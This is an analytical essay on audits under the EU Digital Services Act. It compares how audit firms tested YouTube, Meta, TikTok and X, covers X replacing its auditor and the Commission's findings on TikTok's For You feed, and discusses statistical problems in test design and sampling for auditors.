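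For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complies but the auditor recommends improvements. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion can issue a disclaimer of opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then publish a report on what it will change, and it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

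### Different tests of the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. Two of the researchers read the reports in full, about 180 pages. For three duties at each platform, the team recorded how the auditor tested compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

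| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Tried to find out whether the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show no adverts based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how TikTok determined age, citing a Commission investigation |
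| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested that the system blocked adverts containing banned keywords |

EY's check at Facebook and Instagram was shallow, but it closely followed the wording of Article 27, which requires an easily accessible function for choosing between options. A platform could pass this check even if switching options hardly changed the feed.

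At YouTube, EY examined the recommendations themselves and found that users' choices influenced them, but it did not report by how much. The size of the effect matters because even a weak control could pass a test for any effect. YouTube's "Not interested" button would pass, although it prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations in the Mozilla experiment.

The claim of "reasonable accuracy" has a similar weakness, because the public report gives no figures or method. If 10% of a platform's users are minors, a model that labels everyone an adult is 90% accurate but protects none of them. An auditor would need to report at least the share of minors the model missed.

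Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on thin evidence. The positive conclusions are more worrying, because a negative conclusion is a defensible response to missing evidence. If platforms learn that a frank auditor will not pass them, they have a reason to hire a less frank one.

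But this pattern comes from four reports by two firms, and only one made the admissions. KPMG may be stricter than EY, or TikTok may have kept worse records than the other platforms.

The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, without the confidential annexes, which contain detailed technical procedures and perhaps the missing accuracy figures. They could not check whether the auditors had done what they described, and they did not interview any auditors, partly because confidentiality agreements would probably have prevented frank answers. The researchers work at KInIT, an institute that develops the automated tests they recommend, so they have an interest in finding ordinary audits inadequate. Still, the auditors' own words support the main finding that the audit firms tested the same duty in very different ways.

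### What KPMG could not establish about TikTok

KPMG said it could not tell whether changing the options had altered TikTok's recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems.

Solarova and colleagues see this as a basic limit of conventional auditing, because an audit examines a system at one point in time while a recommender keeps retraining on new data. That seems too pessimistic. Auditors routinely check a whole year's payments, provided the company has kept the records. TikTok could save every version of its recommender, with the date of each change, the reason for it and the results of a standard test.

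Suppose the test measures how much pressing "Not interested" reduces recommendations on a topic, and the reduction is 60% every week until March, when an update lowers it to 12%. An auditor reading the log would find the fault and its date without understanding the network. If TikTok repaired the button in May, an auditor who tested it only in June would miss the fault.

EU trading rules already require this kind of record. The nearest equivalent in these four DSA articles is a much looser duty to keep the documents behind risk assessments. KPMG's difficulty may therefore have had more to do with change control, the weak point at Two Sigma, than with opacity. The cause is unclear from its published statement.

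### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter than the other firms. Albert found that, of the 19 first-round audits, only FTI's reached negative conclusions on risk assessment and risk reduction under Articles 34 and 35. The other auditors mostly checked that the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure.

FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's assessment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected it to consider whether the policy could also increase risk, since posts that stay online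 can still do harm.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, saying that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the obligations was unclear, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Such a conflict is possible, but it does not explain why X could not produce a document it claimed to have.

For the second round, X hired BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold a conclusion, in many cases, on any obligation the Commission is investigating. BDO withheld its conclusions on the articles under investigation, so its audit neither confirmed nor reversed FTI's earlier negative conclusions on them.

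The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He objects that withholding removes outside scrutiny where it is most needed, possibly for years if a platform appeals. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts the practice has a sound legal basis.

The stated reason is also weak because an auditor can say what its own evidence shows without claiming to know everything the Commission knows. FTI did this in its audit of X while the Commission's investigation was open. The Commission had not formally addressed the practice when Albert wrote.

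X rejected its auditor's criticism and then replaced the auditor with one whose industry group had announced in advance that it would avoid the subject. X was free to change auditors, and some other EU audit regimes require companies to do so periodically to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients. Changing auditors also does not always lead to a gentler audit. Only one other of the 19 services, the shopping site AliExpress, switched in the second round. KPMG had audited it in the first round, and by the third its auditor was FTI, which judged its safeguards inadequate.

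### Later rounds

Platforms published the second round of audit reports in late November 2025. A negative conclusion can disappear between rounds even if the platform has not improved. X refused to make the changes that its previous auditor, FTI, had recommended, but its negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 disappeared because the new auditor withheld its opinion.

Overall opinions are also a poor measure of progress, because one failure is enough to make them negative. They hardly distinguish a platform with one minor failing from a platform with ten serious ones. Suppose a platform has 30 obligations, each with an independent 10% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of at least one negative conclusion is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If the platform halves the risk for each obligation to 5%, the chance is still 79%.

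Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors had again withheld conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG did so for TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency obligations and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven areas out of its conclusions on the shopping site Shein, some of them about how Shein explained its recommender systems and let users change them. An auditor can check those explanations and controls by using the site, regardless of what the Commission's files contain.

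Risk assessments are also getting harder to compare over time. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into a single report, 45% shorter than the two it replaced, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok and several other companies changed their scoring too.

Platforms also have a lot of freedom over what their reports cover. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed the risks of Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its service. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

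### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

The Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are accusations that TikTok can answer before the Commission decides.

The February findings concerned addictive design, including endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Any platform can measure these without explaining its recommendations. The July findings concerned minors' accounts.

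The third set, on 6 November, was about the For You feed. The Commission said the feed could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, because it keeps recommending more of whatever a user watches (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, arguing that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition.

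The Commission thinks TikTok's ways of breaking these loops fail. Officials said that its methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "not interested" stopped working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission says this happens because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*.

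This partly agrees with the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, in which a rejected topic could return once an account started watching it again. A person who is tired of sad videos but still watches some to the end would give TikTok the same mixed signals.

TikTok rejected the findings, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right because officials keep their test methods secret, which they say is necessary to stop platforms from gaming the tests. TikTok, however, has the right to examine the evidence.

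### What investigators had that audits lacked

In its case on TikTok's For You feed, the Commission obtained the company's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If the findings hold up, they will be a strong example of a regulator establishing how a learned system behaves without tracing its internal computation.

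Internal data can include the results of experiments that outsiders could not run. TikTok did not give about 10% of its users, a control group, the design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes. Investigators could use such a group to measure whether the changes worked. But withholding the changes raises the same ethical objection that applied to Facebook when it switched off safety measures for some users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, though this does not establish that the changes would have saved him.

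Auditors have considerable legal powers of their own. Article 37 obliges platforms to give them access to relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Commission's rules on audits define tests to include experiments and checks of algorithmic systems. So auditors could have run tests like the Commission's without a change in the law.

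Time and money are more likely obstacles. Officials say they spent two and a half years building their testing tools, while an accounting firm has to finish its work within a yearly cycle and its client pays for the audit. The Commission's thorough approach is also slow. Almost 33 months passed between the opening of the TikTok case and the findings on its feed. A yearly audit ought to be quicker, but KPMG withheld its opinions on TikTok's risk duties in the first round because of this investigation.

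### Meta and X

The Meta case over recommendations is at an earlier stage. On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. It said Meta had not considered available information about how long minors used the apps at night, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. The Commission wants recommendations that depend less on engagement. *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026) reports that the Commission is still examining how the two recommender systems affect minors.

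The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, but only for breaching transparency duties. It continued to investigate X's risk management, which FTI had criticised, and appears not to have published a decision on it since. Nor had it reached a decision in its investigation of Grok by 3 December 2026.

### Removing viewing time from the feed

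The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. In September 2026 it also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals.

TikTok could remove viewing time as an input without being able to interpret its network, but the effect is hard to predict because other inputs carry some of the same information. For example, if the system still records when it served each video, the gap between two videos shows roughly how long the user spent on the first. TikTok would also have to remove those records or make them less precise.

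A feed ranked without viewing time would also depend more on likes, comments and shares, which many users rarely give. This could favour posts that people argue about, as happened when Facebook gave more weight to comments in 2018. A randomised test could show whether removing viewing time reduces repetition and whether it causes worse problems, but not how it would change what people post.

### Behavioural tests in audits

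Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run tests with simulated users, like those outside researchers run on TikTok and YouTube, alongside ordinary audits, which can also check security, staffing and moderation policies. They admit that the tests are difficult to build, often unrealistic and hard to reproduce. Auditors have some advantages over outside researchers, because the platform could confirm that it was treating the test accounts as ordinary ones.

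The researchers give the example of a test for whether a platform profiles minors for adverts. The test compares accounts aged 14 to 17 with accounts aged 18 to 25 that show the same interests. It might run for 20 days, with up to an hour of activity a day. If the younger group does not see significantly fewer adverts matching its interests than the older group, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

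This rule can produce errors in both directions. Suppose 20% of adverts would match an account's interests by chance, and 40% of the adverts shown to adults match. If the platform does not profile minors, 20% of the adverts they see will match. But if the auditor records only 20 adverts per group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 14 percentage points, so the real 20-point gap is not statistically significant. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

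A platform that profiles minors slightly less than adults might show minors 35%, compared with 40% for adults. With 2,000 adverts per group, chance typically produces a gap of only 1.5 points, so the 5-point difference is statistically significant and the platform passes even though it still profiles minors.

The auditor could solve the problem by adding a third group and comparing minors' accounts that have shown interests with those that have shown none. The first platform would show about 20% to both, and the second would show 35% to one and 20% to the other.

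### Choosing what to sample

Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors choose samples of content to suit each risk. Auditors could take one sample before moderation, to see what people upload, and another afterwards, to see what the platform missed. The Commission's rules already require auditors to justify the size of each sample and their method of choosing it.

A simple random sample is poor at finding rare content. If one view in 1,000 is of an illegal post, a random sample of 1,000 views has a 37% chance of containing none. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily from the topics, languages or regions where they expect violations.

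Sampling individual posts also cannot detect a rabbit hole, however large the sample. Suppose 40% of the videos shown to 1% of users are about sadness, compared with 0.5% of those shown to everyone else. Sad videos then make up about 0.9% of all views, which seems harmless, and each video would pass inspection. To find the users who are shown so many of them, the auditor has to sample whole feeds, with the videos in the order they appeared.

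Sampling standards would make audits easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid ones might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes to their algorithms. The Commission could standardize a few measurements, such as how much less of a topic users see a day and a month after using each control, and let auditors add others.

### Access to models

Sekwenz and colleagues also cite research arguing that auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. The TikTok case suggests that auditors can establish harm from these alone, but finding the cause takes more. To learn whether viewing time outweighs "not interested", an auditor could ask TikTok to rerun its ranking for a sample of users without the viewing-time signal and compare the lists. This requires TikTok's real model and logs, but not an interpretation of the network. The code X has published would not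 be enough for this test, because X withheld the weights and the trained parameters.

### Who should appoint the auditor

Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms, publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial audits as possible safeguards against auditors' dependence on their clients. Rotation would stop a platform from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but it would not have stopped X from replacing FTI with BDO. The Commission could instead assign the auditor and still make the platform pay. That would have prevented X from choosing FTI's successor, though X could still have disputed FTI's findings.

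Appointing auditors independently would not by itself stop them from withholding opinions, because the firms that do so carry out most of the audits. The Commission could require auditors to publish their tests and results even when they don't reach a legal conclusion. In TikTok's case, KPMG would then report how much selecting "not interested" reduced recommendations on a topic after a week of normal use, and the Commission would decide whether that was enough.
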